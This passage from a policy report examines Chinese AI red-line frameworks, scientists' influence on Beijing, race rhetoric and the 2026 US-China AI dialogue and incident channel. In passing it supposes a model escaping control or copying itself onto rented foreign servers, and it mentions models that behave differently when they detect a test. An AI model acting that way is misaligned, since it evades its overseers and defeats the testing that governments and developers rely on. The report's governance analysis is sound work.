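Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has done the most detailed Chinese work on turning red lines into working rules. Its paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" to warn that a model is nearing a red one. The proposal closely follows the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement, which two of the laboratory's scientists had signed.

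In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a full risk management framework for developers to adopt. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on its further development or release. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework links this line to standard sets of test questions on hazardous biology and laboratory work. These tests are easy to repeat and their results are easy to compare, but a good score doesn't prove that a model could guide a novice through a real experiment.

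The laboratory also published its first results that month. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line in any of seven risk areas. Most crossed the yellow line for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, but none crossed the yellow lines for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Two Chinese teams had reached opposite verdicts about "red lines" within eight months, which suggests that the verdict can depend as much on how a line is defined as on the model.

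The partners have since issued a version 2.0, with red lines in areas including hacking, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation was not on the Beijing list. In November 2026 Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI added a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the same red lines but calls for warnings to trigger earlier, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model after releasing its weights. Z.AI is the new name of Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement, so at least one company has moved from endorsing red lines to helping write rules for its own kind of product, though the rules remain voluntary.

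### Do the scientists influence the state?

The scientists have access to officials. After the Beijing meeting they presented the red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' account, and it names no official and reports no promise. That September, Ya-Qin Zhang went further in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), another announcement by the organisers. He said that many governments, "including China", had used the statements in making policy, but he gave no example.

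Xue's record is firmer evidence. In 2021 the science ministry's advisory body, which Xue chaired, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The 2023 Initiative contains almost the same demand. So at least one IDAIS signatory had helped put the idea into an official document two years before the first dialogue.

The China AI Safety and Development Association gives several of the signatories a more formal platform. It debuted in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua, with Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng among the people who built it. It mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, does not test models itself. Singer and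 colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. They suspect that Beijing backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions, and they thought a 2025 speech by Xi showed signs of the association's influence.

The best evidence that the scientists' concerns have reached regulators is the discussion of loss of control that Sheehan and Singer found in the national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. This framework is separate from the Shanghai laboratory's document, which is also numbered 2.0. The standards committee TC260 issued the national framework, which added a system for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained the new version on the internet regulator's website. Wang wrote that its core aim had moved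 from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that it was meant to protect even humanity's long-term survival, China Daily reported. The argument appeared under Wang's name, but the regulator was at least willing to publish it.

China's leaders then used similar language. In July 2026 Xi spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official remarks compiled by MIRI, an American AI safety institute. The chair's statement from that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) includes a call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", the demand missing from the 2025 Action Plan. But leaders may have reached these views independently of the scientists, since AI systems had also become much more capable by then.

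Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical, arguing that academic debate seems to have had little effect on policy and that the internet regulator has preferred updating frameworks to issuing new binding rules. This is consistent with Beijing's record so far. It has adopted the scientists' vocabulary, but Framework 2.0 is not binding, and none of China's international proposals includes the foreign audits or trade penalties the scientists proposed.

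The signatories speak only for themselves and cannot commit China to anything. But they include a former vice foreign minister and employees of a government-backed think tank, who would be unlikely to sign a text that Beijing strongly opposed, and Tsinghua has publicised the London statement in two languages. The statements are therefore fairly good evidence of what the leadership tolerates, but much weaker evidence of what it will do.

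### Chinese doubts about extreme risks

Some Chinese experts think other dangers should come before catastrophic risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a large group mostly from Chinese companies and institutes, ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they already cause harm. It calls catastrophic risks "insufficiently understood", since nobody knows what conditions would trigger them. Party leaders have been similarly cautious. When they called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

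These doubts don't divide Chinese experts neatly into two camps. Zeng co-led the World Internet Conference report, and Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang are listed as contributors, although it doesn't represent the views of any individual or country. The report still calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and keep a way to shut systems down wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. A regulator who shared these doubts about catastrophe could therefore accept much of what the scientists proposed in Venice, while devoting most staff and money to tackling fraud and deepfakes.

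## Does China think it is in a race, and what has it agreed with the United States?

China's leaders accept that their country competes with the United States in AI, but they reject the American view that this is a race one side must win. Their policies mainly aim to spread AI through the economy, although some Chinese companies say they want to build systems smarter than people. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By late November they had not said publicly which incidents would count or who would staff the line.

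### The American language of winning

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race", best sums up American race rhetoric. In it, the White House declared that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compared this to the space race. It also called for policies meant to hold China back, including stricter enforcement of chip export controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies that set AI rules.

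Other Americans have gone further. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

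President Trump said on 13 September 2026 that he worried about losing America's edge over China in AI and that winning the race would help address the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

### How Chinese speakers answer

China's leaders complain that talk of a race serves to justify containment. Premier Li Qiang warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China had made the same complaint in the 2023 Initiative's clause against exclusive groups. Xi raised the complaint directly with Trump in September 2026. According to the foreign ministry's account, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said the two countries "may have competition", but the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other".

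The complaint has some merit, since the White House plan links winning to chip controls. But the controls date from 2022, and American officials have defended them mainly on military grounds. The United States would probably keep many of them even if it stopped talking about a race.

A second answer is that racing makes accidents more likely. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can press the accelerator with confidence. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said at the Paris AI summit the next month that worsening relations were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks, which was "very unfortunate". Zeng Yi and his British and Chinese colleagues had argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that misunderstandings between cultures damage trust more than people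 often suppose. Fu and Zeng also signed the IDAIS statement from Venice, which asked states to cooperate on safety while they compete.

These speakers' argument applies more strongly to the Manhattan Project and sabotage proposals, because a government that expected sabotage might mistake a failure in its own data centre for an attack. None of the speakers was responding to either proposal in particular.

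At home, Chinese leaders stress that the country must catch up. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to "recognise the gaps" and redouble its efforts. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese scholars also write openly about rivalry. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes "strategic competition in advanced technologies" as still intensifying. So China's objection to race rhetoric is partly an objection to how the United States competes.

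### Spreading AI or sprinting to superintelligence?

China's main AI policy focuses on the use of AI. In its AI Plus plan of August 2025, the State Council called for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it set no date for reaching AGI. Two months later, the party leadership used competitive language in its proposals for the next five-year plan, calling on China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI, but it was referring to industrial applications.

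Two things suggest that Beijing isn't rushing to build AGI. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which would be odd for a country that expected whoever built superintelligence first to win. China also appears to put self-reliance ahead of speed. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" as China built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", so a government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would presumably buy every Nvidia chip it could.

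The evidence that China is racing toward AGI comes mostly from companies. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI" and that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing infrastructure over three years. The state has also shown some interest. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to general AI.

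Chinese models have also been catching up with American ones. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). These figures probably understate the gap, because scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum score. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, pointed out that Chinese developers can shape the world market without matching American ones everywhere.

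It is hard to tell whether China emphasises the use of AI by choice or because it lacks chips. A country short of computing power would benefit from spreading cheap models widely even if its leaders badly wanted superintelligence. Chinese firms also rent computing power in data centres abroad, so they evidently want more than they have at home.

The public evidence fits a country competing hard for AI's economic benefits better than one with a state-run crash programme for superintelligence. It can't rule out a secret programme. Chinese AI could also be unsafe without one, because a company could build a system it can't control even if the government hadn't asked for it.

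Beijing dislikes race rhetoric, but it has not supported slowing down. In September 2026 both Xi and Trump rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*.

### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. They announced no agreement, and no second round followed while Joe Biden was president.

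When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they both affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance. It also did not cover the use of AI in systems that inform such a decision, such as early-warning systems.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of AI talks. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said they had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two leaders signed nothing on AI guardrails, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

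The AI talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

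China's commerce ministry described this as the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The trade setting gives the talks senior leaders and a regular timetable. But it also leaves AI safety to negotiators who mainly deal with tariffs, and makes it easier for either side to hold up one subject because of a dispute about another.

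### The September agreement

Trump's public position was much less cooperative than Bessent's. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Trump was partly right, because Xi had not asked for a slowdown. But according to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control.

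The governments announced their agreement at the end of Xi's visit. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which the White House said both sides had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
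| Purpose of the dialogue | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The substance is almost identical, but the difference in names could mislead. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for all AI, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is no evidence that either government has accepted scientists' warnings about systems far more capable than people.

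The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The United States opposes global rules but is willing to deal with China directly, so the agreement contradicts Trump's UN speech less than it first seems to. China wants both global rules and direct agreements with the United States.

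### What the incident channel still lacks

Some Americans have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But governments control their own nuclear missiles, whereas AI incidents will often begin inside private companies. A government can only warn the other side about what its companies have told it. It may also hesitate to report that a model has escaped, because doing so would reveal a security failure and the model's capabilities.

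Chinese state media have given a fairly detailed account of what the channel needs. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November talks in *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?* (2026), citing an unnamed person involved in the Chinese negotiations. It had three parts:

- **Risk levels.** The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
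- **Incident reporting.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a country failed to report. A verbal agreement would not be enough.
- **Wider participation.** China should take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries should have a say.

The agenda covers models escaping or going out of control, and its demand for consequences goes further than anything in China's own international proposals. The agenda is not an official document, so Beijing could drop any part of it without breaking a promise. Its call for wider participation would be the hardest part to reconcile with American opposition to global rules.

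Bessent described a looser arrangement on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between "our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would be useful even without a duty to report, but it would not establish when either government should contact the other.

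A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a model at a Chinese company copied itself onto rented servers in another country, for example, it is unclear whether China would have to tell the United States at all, or could wait until its engineers knew what had gone wrong.

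American specialists have suggested starting small. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to measure loss-of-control risks and how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. These suggestions are more realistic than a treaty, but if sharing is voluntary, governments are likely to share least during a serious incident, because they then have the most to hide.

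### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi called on the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

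Trump also told NBC that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua didn't mention guardrails in its account of the meeting. The phrase is best taken as Trump's description of a friendly conversation, since nobody has named anything the guardrails would forbid.

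Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He then said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader version would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the narrower one might not. Either would go further than the 2024 statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

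China's account does not mention this agreement either. Beijing would have little reason to object, since its June 2026 white paper already called for weapon systems to stay under human control at all times. But in 2024 the two presidents affirmed the principle jointly, while the evidence this time is a television interview with one American official. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

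There is also no clear sign that the dialogue round due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua reported no separate session there. A commentary by Gilad Abiri, published in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, had a caption that still described the round as set for that month. Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

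### Chip controls and cooperation

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, closing one of the main ways around the earlier rules.

Earlier in the year, however, Washington had eased its export controls on the H200 and some mid-range chips, and China had suspended its own controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. Both steps were in place by the May summit, according to DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Xi's main requests in September included looser chip controls, Roytburg reported.

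The dispute is hard to settle because each side sees the other's position as a danger. Bessent argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that criminals and others use in cyberattacks. Beijing sees the same policy as containment justified on safety grounds. Pakistan, a member of WAICO, similarly warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

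Chip controls also make technical cooperation riskier for China. If Chinese officials shared detailed test results, they would help Washington judge how well its restrictions were working and where to tighten them. American officials, in turn, worry that sharing their best testing methods could help Chinese developers improve their models.

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new restrictions, and Xi still called for coordination. But Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders made no breakthrough on chips, and that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought they might turn to farm trade because it was easier. Their next meeting was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a decision on tariffs was already pending.
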